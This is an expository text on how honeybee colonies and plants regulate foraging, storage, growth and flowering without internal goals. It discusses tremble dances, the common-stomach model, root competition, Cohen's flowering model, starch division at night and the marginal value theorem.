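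To find out what the tremble dance does, Seeley released at once dozens of foragers that his assistants had caught at the feeders. Two to four times as many foragers then arrived at the hive, search times rose to 30–40 seconds, and tremble dancing began. Over the next two hours, search times fell back to 10–12 seconds, although even more foragers were arriving. The colony could evidently now handle more nectar. The number of waggle dancers had stayed about the same despite the extra foragers, so each forager had become less likely to recruit others.

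Seeley admits that this evidence is correlational. Something else happening at the same time could have raised the colony's capacity. He also did not establish whether new receivers joined or the existing ones worked harder. Tremble dancers wander through the area where nurse bees care for the brood, so he suspected that nurses had switched jobs.

The tremble dance has causes other than a long search for a receiver. *The tremble dance of honey bees* (2003) reports tremble dances by bees that found receivers quickly but had met crowding at the food source, which suggests that the dance has another function. According to *Dancing attraction* (2017), researchers had still not fully identified which bees receive the dance's information.

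Seeley translates part of the dance's message as "already we have more nectar coming into the hive than we can handle". This describes the usual conditions well, but his experiments don't show that the dancer thinks this. Her visit to a rich source and her long search are enough to explain her response.

Together, the two dances keep collecting and processing in balance. When receivers are scarce, tremble dances help to bring in more of them, and a drop in waggle dancing limits the growth in foragers. When receivers are plentiful, foragers go back to recruiting more foragers. *How bees tune their dancing* (2006) also notes that foragers at an unchanging source are more likely to dance when the colony's intake is low. This is persistence in Nagel's sense, but the colony returns to a short search for a receiver, not to a quantity of honey. Keeping that search short may help the colony to survive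 the winter.

### What sets the amount

Empty comb influences how much honey a colony ends up with, and a balance between collecting and processing does not determine the total. In 1978, while nectar was plentiful, Thomas Rinderer and Jon Baxter gave some colonies 4.06 square metres of empty comb and others 1.88. The colonies with more comb gathered and stored significantly more honey.

The bees may respond to the smell of empty comb. Rinderer (1981) reported in *Volatiles from empty comb increase hoarding by the honey bee* that substances evaporating from empty comb make bees hoard more. But extra comb also helps receivers find a cell, which shortens the foragers' search, and gives the bees more surface on which to spread nectar to dry. The field experiment can't separate these effects, because the extra comb supplied all of them at once.

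Researchers often study hoarding in cages, where they give a small group of workers some comb and a syrup feeder and measure how much syrup the bees move. This makes it easy to change one thing at a time, such as a smell. However, caged bees do not fly to flowers, choose between flower patches or wait for receiver bees to unload them, and they often have no queen or brood. A cage test can show that a smell makes workers move more syrup, but not how much of a free colony's honey depends on that response.

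Colonies store pollen, their source of protein, differently from honey. Jennifer Fewell and Mark Winston raised the pollen stores of some colonies and lowered those of others. Both groups returned to their earlier levels within 16 days, which suggests a set point, a level that the colony tends to restore. Colonies with more pollen also reared more brood, so the amount stored matters for reproduction.

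In a later experiment that changed pollen stores gradually, six out of seven responses were abrupt, with pollen foraging changing in a step when the stores passed a certain level. This happened because new foragers joined, not because existing ones worked harder. It is less clear what a forager detects. Nurses turn pollen into protein-rich food and give some of it to foragers, so receiving a lot of it may discourage foragers from collecting more. In colonies with extra pollen, pollen foragers do receive more protein building blocks. But Schmickl and Karsai describe experiments by Claudia Dreller and David Tarpy in which foraging followed the ratio of pollen to larvae in the areas that bees could enter, even though smells could pass through the barriers to the other areas. This suggests that foragers may need to inspect the comb themselves.

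The comb experiment gives no sign that honey has a set point of this kind. Colonies with more room stored more honey, and beekeepers depend on this when they add boxes and take the surplus. Pollen reserves last only a few days, so a colony soon uses up any excess, whereas honey keeps. Colonies do respond to how much food they have, since a well-supplied colony exploits only rich patches of flowers and a hungry one also uses poorer ones. In a review of foraging experiments, Collison concludes that the value of nectar and pollen to a colony changes with the colony's state, and that individual foragers adjust their behaviour accordingly. Such adjustments can affect how fast honey accumulates even if the colony has no target for the total.

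### The common stomach

Schmickl and Karsai show that a colony could return to a stable level of supplies without storing a target number and comparing its supplies with it. They call a shared pool of food or workers a common stomach. When the pool is full, it is hard to add to and easy to draw from, and when it is nearly empty, it is easy to add to and hard to draw from. Bees can keep the pool fairly steady by responding to how hard it is to add to or draw from.

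In their mathematical model, one common stomach is the protein available to the nurses:

Ω = P / (K × n)

Here P is the colony's protein store, n is the number of nurses and K is the most protein that one nurse can hold. Inactive foragers start collecting pollen at a rate proportional to 1 − Ω, and pollen foragers stop at a rate proportional to Ω. If α and β are the basic rates of starting and stopping, the number of pollen foragers stays constant when:

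pollen foragers / inactive foragers = (α / β) × (1 − Ω) / Ω

Suppose α and β are equal. When Ω is 0.8, there is one pollen forager for every four inactive foragers. If a week of rain lowers Ω to 0.5, the two groups become equal in number. The additional pollen foragers bring in pollen, Ω rises, and some of them stop foraging. Protein therefore tends towards a stable level, although the equations contain no desired level of protein.

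The other common stomach is the receivers' capacity to take nectar:

Φ = N / (N + C)

N is the nectar waiting in foragers' crops, and C is the amount receivers can take in an hour. If N equals C, Φ is 0.5, and if N is three times C, Φ is 0.75. Nectar foragers stop more often when Φ is high or when protein is short. Since nectar and pollen foragers come from the same pool of workers, a shortage of pollen shifts foraging away from nectar. Simulated larvae also die more often when protein is short, and workers regain half the protein in the larvae they eat.

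Schmickl and Karsai started one simulation with every forager inactive, and the colony settled into a stable state in which about 10 per cent of active foragers collected pollen. When they suddenly changed the colony's stocks or flows of food, shifts in the bees' tasks quickly compensated. The model could also account for a variety of colony-level behaviour reported in several published experiments. This shows that such rules are sufficient to produce this behaviour, but other rules might fit the same results.

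In the model, honey in the comb increases as bees process nectar and decreases as they eat it, but the amount stored does not affect any forager's behaviour. The receivers' capacity stays fixed even if the comb fills up, whereas in a real hive they would have trouble finding space. The model also leaves out births and deaths of adult bees, so it covers only short periods. It explains how a colony might regulate the flow of food, but it does not explain how the colony comes to have the right amount of honey in October.

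### How the comb gets its pattern

The arrangement of the stores also looks planned. Brood usually occupies the middle of a comb, with a band of pollen around it and honey above and towards the edges. This keeps pollen close to the nurse bees who need it. In the 1990s the biologist Scott Camazine argued that the pattern could arise without a plan, from habits that each depend only on nearby cells.

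In his account, the queen lays mostly near existing brood, while other bees put pollen and nectar in any empty cell they find. Nurses take food mainly from cells near the brood, so those cells empty fastest and become free for eggs or more food. Food lasts longer farther out, but the bees still eat most pollen within about four days of collecting it. More nectar than pollen comes in, so nectar usually replaces the eaten pollen, and honey gradually fills the edges. Near the brood, the rapid emptying keeps making room for fresh pollen, which forms the band.

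Later observations support part of Camazine's account. For *The development of honey bee colonies*, Colin, Bruce and colleagues (2018) set up 16 hives in Sydney, each with 2 kg of bees and a queen, and photographed the combs at eight inspections over about a year. As the brood area grew, the bees used up the honey near the centre first, as the account predicts.

But the bees did not seem to place honey wholly at random. Once each hive had a second box on top, the upper combs directly above those with the most brood tended to hold the most honey. If workers filled cells at random and nurses emptied those nearest the brood, one would expect those combs to hold less honey than the others. Earlier experiments had also found that bees prefer to store honey in certain places, including above the brood.

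Colin and colleagues inspected the hives at least four weeks apart, so the photographs don't fully distinguish where bees put honey from where they later removed it. The colonies also received large amounts of syrup from a feeder inside the hive, which affected how much honey was in the comb next to the feeder. Still, the evidence makes purely random placement unlikely. It does not show that the bees have a plan of the comb, because a worker could prefer cells above the brood by responding to warmth or smell.

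### A winter the workers never see

Workers that emerge in summer usually live for about four to six weeks, while those that emerge in autumn can live for about six months. Workers that survive the winter collect nectar in early spring, but few of them are alive by summer. The queen may live through several winters, but she does not store honey. Most of the workers that store honey in summer have therefore never lived through a winter, and can't have learned from experience that the colony will need the honey then.

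The experiments did not look directly for an inherited representation of winter, and they don't rule one out. But they show that storing and recruiting depend on conditions that can change independently of what the colony will need. Removing receivers sharply reduced recruitment although the colony's need for food had not fallen, and extra comb increased storing although the colony did not need more honey for the winter. A bee that responds to search time, empty cells and the smell of comb would behave this way without any internal state that represented winter.

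In a cold climate, a colony eats roughly 20 kg of honey or more over the winter. The bees cluster together and shiver their flight muscles to keep warm instead of hibernating. Honey also lets them rear brood while it is still cold, so the colony has many foragers when the first flowers open.

In the 1970s, before the parasitic mite *Varroa* reached North America, Seeley followed wild colonies near Ithaca, New York. About a quarter of newly founded colonies survived their first winter, compared with nearly four fifths of established ones. A new colony has to build most of its comb, eventually more than a square metre, in the same season that it collects its first stores. With so many colonies dying, inherited differences in how readily workers store honey could strongly affect which colonies survive to reproduce.

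Tropical honeybees face periods without flowers but no long cold season. African subspecies of the western honeybee generally store less honey than European ones, use more of their food to rear brood and swarm more often, and a whole colony may leave its nest when food runs short. The giant honeybee of southern Asia, *Apis dorsata*, migrates between areas that flower at different times. This contrast would be expected if long winters had favoured large stores, much as milder winters favoured the 5 kg colonies in the invented example. However, these bees also differ in their predators and nest sites, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of winter. Selection could have produced the difference by changing how strongly workers respond to empty comb, or how soon a growing colony swarms.

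## How plants direct their growth

A worker bee has a brain, whether or not anything in it represents winter, while a plant has no nervous system. A plant can't move to a better spot, but it can change where, when and how much it grows. These changes come from chemistry in cells that detect little beyond their immediate surroundings.

### Bending towards light

A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the window, a response called phototropism. Charles Darwin and his son Francis studied it in grass seedlings. *phot1 Inhibition of ABCB19 Primes Lateral Auxin Fluxes in the Shoot Apex* explains that the tip of the shoot senses the light. A signal then spreads to the tissue below, which bends.

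The light receptors are proteins called phototropins, which sit at a cell's outer membrane and become active in blue light. The side of the shoot facing the window gets more light than the far side, so its phototropins are more active. According to *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana*, plant scientists consider this difference essential for starting the response.

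Auxin, a hormone that makes shoot cells lengthen, passes from cell to cell through exporter proteins. *Genetic screen for factors mediating PIN polarization in gravistimulated Arabidopsis thaliana hypocotyls* describes how the position of these proteins in each cell's membrane controls which way auxin flows. When light comes from one side, auxin builds up on the shaded side. The cells there lengthen more than those on the lit side, so the stem curves towards the light.

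*Light and gravity signals synergize in modulating plant development* describes two experiments on the auxin step. In one, a physical barrier between the lit and shaded sides of maize shoots stopped the difference in auxin from forming. In the other, researchers labelled the auxin and found that it moved sideways across the shoot. According to *Functional characterization of Arabidopsis phototropin 1 in the hypocotyl apex*, it is unknown how the phototropins cause this movement.

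A cell near the tip of the shoot responds to the light falling on its own receptors, and a cell lower down lengthens according to the auxin that reaches it. No cell registers where the window is. Once the shoot points at the light, both sides receive about the same amount, the difference in auxin shrinks and the bending stops. Turning the pot starts it again. The shoot therefore has the plasticity and persistence that Nagel asked for, although no part of it represents the direction it ends up pointing. Gravity also shifts auxin from one side to the other, so the final angle is often a compromise between the responses to light and gravity.

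### More root in richer soil

Soil is patchy, and a plant does better if it puts most of its roots where the nutrients are. In many species, a root that grows into a patch rich in nitrate produces more or longer side branches there. Signals from the rest of the plant strengthen this response when nitrogen is short. All the roots depend on the same supply of sugar from the leaves, so vigorous growth in one patch reduces the sugar available to roots elsewhere. A plant can end up with most of its roots in the better patches without any part of it comparing the patches.

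In *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice*, Shemesh, Arbiv and colleagues (2010) gave different roots of the same pea plants different nutrient supplies, some steady and some changing. The plants grew more root in richer patches. They also put more growth into roots whose supply was increasing, even when their other roots were in richer soil. Shemesh and colleagues suggest that plants can respond to the resources they are about to have as well as those they have now. A rising supply is a cue to a better supply later, and a root could respond to it simply by becoming less sensitive to its recent nutrient level, so that an increase has a stronger effect than a steady supply.

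Growing more root in nutrient-rich patches can increase a plant's total growth. *Strength and size of phosphorus-rich patches determine the foraging strategy* reports that *Neyraudia reynaudiana*, a tall grass, grew more root in phosphorus-rich patches and grew more overall as a result. But species differ in how precisely they forage. *Root-fungal interactions upon resource foraging in heterogeneous soils* found that precision varied among nine species. In *Morphological Traits Shape Foraging Scale but Not Precision*, three of four tree species lengthened their roots in patches with extra nutrients, while the fourth also responded to patches with extra water.

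Oxford University's *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to 'gamble'* (2016) describes how Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh tested whether roots also respond to how much the supply of nutrients varies. They grew pea plants with the roots of each split between two pots, and first confirmed that the plants grew more root in the richer pot. They then gave both pots the same average concentration of nutrients, but held the concentration constant in one and varied it in the other.

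They expected the better pot to depend on the average. If the average is too low for a plant to thrive, a variable supply may sometimes provide enough, but a constant one never will. If the average is high, a plant gains little from a temporary increase and could be harmed by a shortage. As predicted, the peas grew more root in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 grams per litre or higher.

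A plant could produce both results without detecting variability. Suppose root growth rises with the square of the nutrient level when nutrients are scarce, and only with the square root when they are plentiful. At the low end, a constant level of 2 gives a growth of 4, while a level that alternates between 0 and 4 gives an average of 8. At the high end, a constant level of 100 gives 10, while a level that alternates between 50 and 150 gives an average of about 9.7. Each root in this example responds only to the nutrients around it at the time, yet the plant as a whole seems to take risks when nutrients are scarce and avoid them when they are plentiful.

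Dener and her co-workers thought that nitrogen's non-linear effects on single roots and on the whole plant might explain some of the results, even if the mechanism did not evolve to deal with risk. Kacelnik said that they did not yet know how the plants sense variance, but that the findings encouraged them to model a pea plant's decisions "just as one would model an intelligent agent". This would make the pea plant an as-if agent, which is compatible with the simple growth curves above.

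### Roots beside a competitor

Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, tested whether neighbouring plants grow extra roots at each other's expense. They grew soybeans in a glasshouse, some each with their own soil and others in pairs that shared twice as much soil and nutrients, so the supply per plant was the same.

The plants that shared soil grew 85 per cent more root. Those with their own soil produced 30 per cent more seed by weight, because they had more pods (8.70 against 7.66), more seeds in each pod (1.87 against 1.72) and slightly heavier seeds. Total plant weight did not differ, so the sharing plants had diverted growth from seed to roots.

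Gersani and colleagues had predicted this from a model of a plant's net gain:

net gain = (u / x) × H(x) − C(u)

Here u is the amount of root the plant grows, and x is the amount that all the plants in the soil grow. H(x) is the total amount of nutrients these roots take up, which rises more and more slowly as roots are added, and C(u) is what the plant uses up on its own roots. Each plant gets a share of the nutrients equal to its share of the roots.

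When a plant has the soil to itself, much of what an extra root takes up would have gone to its other roots anyway. In shared soil, part of that uptake would have gone to the neighbour instead. The plant therefore gains more from an extra root in shared soil, even though the root adds no more to the total uptake, and both plants grow too many roots.

Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, reconstructs the model with specific numbers. A plant with its own soil does best with 2.62 units of root. Two plants sharing twice the soil settle at 3.02 units each, and ten plants sharing ten times the soil settle at 3.40. By Cabal's equations, these amounts give each plant a net gain of 0.340 alone, 0.333 as one of two and 0.313 as one of ten. Cabal prints much lower gains for the shared cases, 0.233 and 0.203, which don't seem to follow from the equations, but in both sets of figures the gain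 falls as more plants share the soil.

At 3.02 units, the pair is at a Nash equilibrium. Both plants would gain if both grew less root, but a plant that cut back alone would lose nutrients to its neighbour. Selection among individual plants can thus favour a response that lowers the yield of the group. The same thing happens above ground, where leaves change the ratio of red to far-red light around them and many plants respond by growing taller. *Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat* notes that such responses can start an arms race that leaves neighbours collectively worse off.

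Critics have questioned whether the soybeans were responding to competition. A plant that shares two pots has access to twice as much soil, and plants often grow more root when they have more room. In *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues tried to remove this difference. They put two plants in each nine-litre pot, one on either side of a divider, so every plant had 4.5 litres. In half of the pots the divider was a plastic film that blocked everything, and in the other half it was a fine nylon mesh that stopped roots but let water and nutrients through.

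Chen and colleagues used 24 pots of soybeans and 24 of sunflowers. The soybeans' root, shoot and seed weights did not differ between the two dividers. The sunflowers with mesh grew less overall, and their root weight was, if anything, lower. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations for the contrast with the earlier soybean experiment. The extra soil may have caused at least some of the root growth in 2001, their soybean variety may respond differently, or nutrients may move through the mesh too slowly for the plants to compete as they do when their roots intermingle.

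Chen and colleagues confirmed that nutrients can cross the mesh, but Cabal also objects that two similar plants deplete the soil on both sides at about the same rate, so nothing drives nutrients across. The plants could exchange chemical signals but would hardly compete for nutrients. On this view the two soybean experiments agree, because the plants respond to soil depletion and not to the neighbour as such.

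Cabal also defends the original design. He treats the lone plants as an estimate of the best amount of root for a given volume of soil. The total volume per plant was the same in both treatments, so it is reasonable to conclude that plants sharing soil grew more root than was good for the pair. The comparison doesn't show why, since depletion by a neighbour and extra room could both have contributed. Cabal suggests growing plants alone while nutrients drain from the soil at different rates, to imitate depletion by a neighbour.

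Results from other species are mixed. Chen and colleagues list oats, wild pansy, big bluestem and field mustard as plants that seem to match their roots to the available nutrients regardless of neighbours. Peas and common beans, like soybeans, have overgrown their roots in some experiments and not in others. *Belowground plant competition* cites a combined analysis of several experiments, which found that competing with other peas probably didn't change how much root peas grew. The model explains how growth that benefits one plant can reduce the group's yield, but the evidence that plants commonly overgrow their roots in this way is weaker than the first soybean result suggested.

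### When to flower

Plants face a similar trade-off over time, because they can't use the same resources for both leaves and seed. An annual plant, which dies at the end of the season, benefits from growing early because a larger plant can make seed faster later. Cohen (1971), in *Maximizing final yield when growth is limited by time*, worked out when such a plant should stop growing and start making seed.

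In a simplified version of his model, a plant begins with mass M₀ and grows by a fraction r each day. On day t it switches, and from then until the season ends on day T it puts all of its production into seed. The total is:

seed = M₀ × e^(rt) × r × (T − t)

The factor e^(rt) is how many times larger the plant has become by the switch. Its daily production is its mass times r, and T − t is the number of days left to make seed. Suppose r is 0.05 a day and the season lasts 100 days.

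| Day of switch | Size at switch (starting mass = 1) | Seed per day | Days left | Total seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.2 | 0.61 | 50 | 30 |
| 75 | 42.5 | 2.13 | 25 | 53 |
| 80 | 54.6 | 2.73 | 20 | 55 |
| 85 | 70.1 | 3.51 | 15 | 53 |
| 95 | 115.6 | 5.78 | 5 | 29 |

The best day to start making seed is day 80, which is 20 days (1/r) before the end. Waiting one more day loses a day's seed but makes the plant about 5 per cent larger, which raises its output on every remaining day. These gains add up to more than the lost day only when more than 20 days are left. Setting the derivative of the seed equation to zero gives the same result, r × (T − t) = 1.

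Cohen's full formula allows for the plant moving some material from its leaves into its seeds at the end. If each gram of leaf produces R grams a day, leaves make up a fraction L of the plant and the plant recovers a fraction c of leaf weight, the switch should come 1/(RL) − c/R days before the end. With R = 0.1, L = 0.5 and c = 0.2, this is 18 days, compared with 20 if the plant recovered nothing, so a plant that can reuse leaf material should grow leaves for a little longer.

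A plant doesn't have to calculate when to flower. At a given latitude, each date has the same day length every year, so day length is a cue to how much of the season is left. Suppose each plant starts flowering when the days become shorter than a threshold it inherits, and this threshold varies between plants. Where the season usually ends on day 100, plants whose threshold is reached near day 80 leave the most seed, so their threshold spreads. The threshold doesn't need to be exact, because switching to flowering five days early or late reduces the amount of seed by less than 4 per cent.

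Plants can detect day length with a simple mechanism. *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small relative of cabbage that researchers use as a model plant, flowers sooner when days are long. Its internal clock causes leaf cells to make a protein called CONSTANS late in the day. The protein breaks down in the dark, so it accumulates only if there is still daylight at that hour. CONSTANS then causes the leaf to make a second protein, which travels to the tip of the shoot and triggers flowering. No step in this process counts seeds or compares possible flowering dates.

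Like other cues, day length can become misleading. If warmer autumns extend the season in the example to 120 days, the best day to switch becomes day 100, which gives 148 units of seed. A plant with the old threshold still switches on day 80 and makes only 109 units.

Seasons also vary from year to year. If half of them end on day 80 and half on day 100, a plant that waits until day 80 makes nothing in the short years. Switching on day 70 then gives the highest average yield, with about 17 units in a short season and 50 in a long one. In *Optimal reproductive efforts and the timing of reproduction of annual plants*, Amir and Cohen (1990) found that a sudden switch is still best in varying seasons if selection maximises the expected yield. In the 1971 model, a varying season made a gradual change best. It matters which quantity a model assumes selection maximises, because selection over many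 years can favour a lower average yield with fewer disastrous years.

*Testing a General Theory for Optimal Flowering Time in Deciduous Perennial Plants* (2026) applies the same reasoning to perennial plants, which survive the winter and must also store food for the next year. In a 1989 model with 28 parameters, Yoh Iwasa and Cohen found that the best flowering time is again 1/f days before the season ends, where f is the plant's maximum relative growth rate. Park, Jackson and colleagues, who wrote the 2026 paper, point out that plants from places with short seasons tend to grow faster, which changes the expected relationship between season length and flowering time. For example, a plant with f = 0.02 in a 150-day season should flower on day 100, and so should a plant with f = 0.01 in a 200-day season.

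Park and colleagues used plants from 15 Swedish populations of purple loosestrife and eight of goldenrod. Researchers had grown each species in a single garden, so any differences between its populations were probably inherited. Flowering time followed the predicted curve when plotted against the average length of the growing season at each population's place of origin. The curve had some freedom to match the data because Park and colleagues fitted the change in growth rate to the populations, and eight goldenrod populations is a small sample. But the gardens show clearly that a plant does not assess the season it is in, because plants that shared a garden and a season flowered at times that suited the places their ancestors came from.

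### Making starch last until dawn

At night a plant can't photosynthesise, so it lives on starch that its leaves stored during the day. If the starch runs out early, the plant starves, and if a lot is left over, the plant could have grown more. *Arabidopsis* uses about 95 per cent of its starch by dawn.

In *Arabidopsis plants perform arithmetic division to prevent starvation at night*, Scialdone, Mugford and colleagues (2013) grew plants with 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness, then turned off the lights 8, 12 or 16 hours after dawn. In each case, the leaves broke down starch at a nearly constant rate that left almost none at the usual time of dawn. When the researchers dimmed the light for a day, the plants stored half as much starch, but it still lasted until about dawn.

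The rate behaves like the result of a division:

rate of starch use = starch left / hours until expected dawn

Suppose a leaf stores 10 units of starch an hour in the light. After 12 hours of light, it has 120 units to last a 12-hour night, so it should use 10 an hour. After 8 hours of light, it has 80 units to last 16 hours and should use 5 an hour. After 16 hours of light, it has 160 units to last 8 hours and should use 20 an hour. The rate stays constant through an ordinary night because the starch and the time left shrink in proportion.

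Plants adjust the rate at which they break down starch during the night, rather than setting it once at dusk. Scialdone and colleagues let some plants begin a normal night and then gave them light from 14 to 19 hours after dawn, which restored their starch to roughly its level at dusk. When darkness returned, the plants had fewer hours in which to use about the same amount of starch, and they broke it down faster.

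The hours until dawn come from the plant's circadian clock, an internal chemical cycle of about a day. In a mutant whose clock runs fast, starch ran out about 21 hours after dawn instead of 24. *Regulatory principles and experimental approaches to the circadian control of starch turnover* describes a test in which researchers kept plants with normal clocks in artificial light-dark cycles of different lengths. Their starch ran out about 24 hours after the last dawn, whatever the length of the cycle. The timing therefore follows the clock, even when the light returns earlier or later than it would in a natural day.

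Scialdone and colleagues proposed two ways that chemical reactions could divide the amount of starch by the time left until dawn. Both assume a molecule S, whose concentration follows the amount of starch, and a molecule T, whose concentration depends on the time left. In the first model, S attaches to the starch grains and allows them to break down, while T detaches S. The concentration of T falls as dawn approaches, so each molecule of S stays attached for longer, and the rate of breakdown depends on S divided by T. In the second model, T rises as dawn approaches, in proportion to 1 divided by the hours left, and S and T act together, so the rate depends on S multiplied by T. The two models fit the data equally well.

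Nobody had identified S or T, so the models show only that ordinary chemical reactions could do the division. One clue to the mechanism comes from six mutants that each lacked a protein involved in breaking down starch. A normal night lasts 12 hours and one that starts four hours early lasts 16, so wild-type plants should use starch, as a fraction of the amount stored, 16/12 or 1.33 times as fast in the normal night. Five mutants adjusted consistently with this ratio, but the sixth did not. It lacked PWD, an enzyme that adds phosphate to the surface of the starch grain, so PWD may be where information about starch and time is combined. Two years later, Scialdone and Howard (2015) still treated the mechanism as an open question in *How plants manage food reserves at night*.

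The starch system comes closer to keeping track of quantities than a bending stem does. Whether S or T would count as a representation is a separate question, but if they did represent something, it would be the current amount of starch and the time, not survival or growth.

### Optimality models of leaves

The flowering and starch models predict what a plant does from what would be best for it. Researchers now model photosynthesis the same way, partly to forecast how much carbon vegetation will absorb in a warmer climate. The temperature at which photosynthesis is fastest is usually higher in plants that have been growing in warmer conditions.

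In *An eco‐evolutionary optimality model explains the acclimated temperature response of photosynthesis*, Gan, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) derive this shift from two assumptions. The first is that a leaf balances its capacity to fix carbon dioxide with its capacity to capture light energy, so that neither is wasted. The second is that it minimises the total resources used to maintain the necessary enzymes and transport water. In the model, a leaf adjusts both capacities to the average midday conditions of the previous 15 days, without forecasting future conditions.

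Gan and colleagues found that the model's predictions were consistent with measurements of leaves from 17 species in growth chambers and with readings from towers that record the exchange of carbon dioxide above vegetation. In an earlier comparison they cite, a land-surface simulation explained 66 per cent of the variation in annual photosynthesis with this kind of model, up from 57 per cent without it.

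Other tests reveal gaps in the models. *Nutrient availability increases photosynthetic capacity without altering the cost of resource use* reports a greenhouse experiment with two species at three levels of fertiliser. The ratio of carbon dioxide inside the leaf to that outside stayed the same, as the models assume. But fertiliser increased the leaves' capacity to fix carbon, and current models predict that capacity from climate alone.

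*Photosynthetic capacity is reduced by warming but unaffected by elevated CO2* reports that seedlings of five boreal tree species adjusted their photosynthetic capacity only weakly in air with extra carbon dioxide, although the researchers had expected a stronger response. The likely reason is that the adjustment depends on sugar. Leaves with extra carbon dioxide often accumulate sugar, which reduces the production of photosynthetic proteins, but these seedlings may have grown fast enough, or had enough nutrients, to use it up. If so, the leaf was responding to sugar as a cue and not to the balance of gains and losses that a model calculates.

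The models also differ over what plants maximise. Gan and colleagues mention models in which plants maximise photosynthesis, net carbon gain or water-use efficiency. Modellers need to choose the measure before they see the results, as with any claim that something optimises.

### Tendrils and intentions

A climbing pea plant finds its support with tendrils, thin modified leaves that curl around what they touch. As the plant grows, its tip and tendrils sweep round in loops, a movement called circumnutation. In *Flexible control of movement in plants*, Guerra, Peressotti and colleagues (2019) asked whether the tendrils only react to a support when they touch it or whether the plant plans its grasp beforehand.

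Researchers filmed pea plants with no support, a thin one or a thick one nearby. According to *Artificial and biological supports are different for pea plants*, plants with a support nearby changed the direction of their loops to approach it. The speed of the tendrils and the distance between their tips also depended on how thick the support was. People do something similar when they open their fingers wider to pick up a larger object.

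Some psychologists treat the similarity as evidence of motor intention, a plan that exists before the movement. *Can Plants Move Like Animals?* suggests that climbing plants "might represent actions in terms of their perceivable consequences", but calls this a strong inference. These results don't justify that inference, because a tendril could approach thick and thin poles differently just by responding to something that differs between them before contact.

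The stem moves in loops because one side grows faster, then another. A cue from the support could shift this growth, much as light from one side does in a seedling. For example, a thick pole blocks more light than a thin one. *Kinematic Evidence of Root-to-Shoot Signaling for the Coding of Support Thickness* proposes that signals from the roots also provide information. Touch then makes the tendril's two sides grow at different rates, so it coils. This mechanical explanation requires no internal model of the coming grasp, though experiments have yet to establish which cues the pea uses.

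*Decision-Making Underlying Support-Searching in Pea Plants* found that longer loops had higher peak speeds (a correlation of 0.715) and compared this to isochrony, people's tendency to move faster over longer distances so that the movement takes about the same time. The plants may produce this pattern without planning. The duration of the loops did not differ significantly between the arrangements of supports, and if something such as the rhythm of growth fixes the duration, a tip that travels farther has to move faster.

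In *Ascent and Attachment in Pea Plants*, Guerra, Bruno and colleagues (2024) followed the movements of successive leaves on the same plant. They propose that the plant works by trial and error, with signals passing between leaves and improving later attempts. Trial and error is easier to reconcile with simple mechanisms than a plan formed in advance. However, later leaves also grow on an older, larger plant whose tip may be closer to the support, so improvement alone does not show that the plant has accumulated information.

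Related work claims that peas can discriminate between different numbers of supports. *Asymmetrical distribution of supports affect pea plants movement and shape* acknowledges that the evidence comes from one variety and that the mechanism still needs testing. More supports on one side would cast more shade there, so a plant could respond without registering their number. To test this, an experimenter could place a single thin pole near a pea but give the plant the shade of a thick pole or of several poles. If the tendrils then opened as they do for a thick pole, a growth response to shade would be enough to explain the movement.

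## Working out a goal from behaviour

Cohen's flowering model starts from something the plant supposedly maximises and predicts what the plant will do. Researchers can also reason the other way, from what an organism does to what it maximises. This is harder, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour, and anyone free to invent goals can find one to fit any behaviour.

### Options, constraints and a currency

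An optimality model has three parts. The options are the things the organism could do. The constraints are the facts that determine what each option yields, and the currency is the quantity the modeller assumes the organism maximises. In Cohen's model, the options are the possible switching days, the constraints are the growth rate and the length of the season, and the currency is total seed. The modeller calculates which option yields the most currency and predicts that the organism will take it.

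The currency is a substitute for fitness, because nobody can trace the effect of one foraging trip on the number of daughter colonies. A common currency for foraging animals is the net rate of energy gain, which is the energy gained minus the energy used, divided by the time taken.

The best-known result of this kind is the marginal value theorem, which Eric Charnov published in 1976. It applies to an animal that feeds in patches, gains less and less the longer it stays in one, and gains nothing while travelling to the next. Let g(t) be the energy gained after t seconds in a patch, and let travel take τ seconds. The average rate of gain, including travel, is g(t) / (τ + t). It is highest if the animal leaves when:

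g′(t) = g(t) / (τ + t)

The left side is the rate of gain at the moment of leaving, and the right side is the average rate. Staying raises the average while the patch yields more than that, and lowers it once the patch yields less.

If g(t) = 10√t, the best stay is exactly as long as the journey. If travel takes 25 seconds, the animal should leave after 25 seconds, when it has gained 50 units and both sides of the equation equal 1 unit a second. If travel takes 100 seconds, it should stay for 100 seconds and leave when the rate has fallen to 0.5 units a second. Animals should therefore take more from each patch when patches are farther apart. Biologists can test this prediction without knowing how an animal decides to leave.

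### Why bees fly home with room in their crops

Honeybee foragers often leave flowers with their crops only partly full, even when plenty of nectar is left. According to the marginal value theorem, a bee should fill her crop before leaving if the nectar never runs low and flying uses no energy. But carrying nectar uses energy, so each extra flower takes slightly more energy than the one before.

In an invented example, a bee that visits n flowers on a trip gains n units of energy, uses 1 + 0.1n + 0.0025n² units and takes 40 + 2n seconds. The 1 is for flying to the patch and back, and 0.1n is for working the flowers with an empty crop. The last term is for carrying the load, and it grows with the square of n because a bee that visits more flowers makes more flights and carries more on the later ones.

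| Flowers | Energy spent | Seconds | Gain divided by cost | Net gain per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.25 | 60 | 4.44 | 0.129 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 80 | 5.00 | 0.200 |
| 40 | 9.00 | 120 | 4.44 | 0.258 |
| 69 | 19.80 | 178 | 3.48 | 0.276 |
| 100 | 36.00 | 240 | 2.78 | 0.267 |

Gain divided by cost is greatest at 20 flowers, and net gain per second is greatest at about 69. The figure of 69 agrees with the marginal value theorem, because the 70th flower would add 0.5525 units in two seconds, or 0.2763 a second, just below the trip's average of 0.2764.

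An observer who knows how much energy and time foraging takes can therefore count flowers to find out which currency fits a bee's behaviour. The count doesn't have to match the prediction exactly, because the peak in net rate is broad. A bee that stopped at 50 flowers would lose about 2 per cent of the best rate, but one that stopped at 20 would lose 28 per cent.

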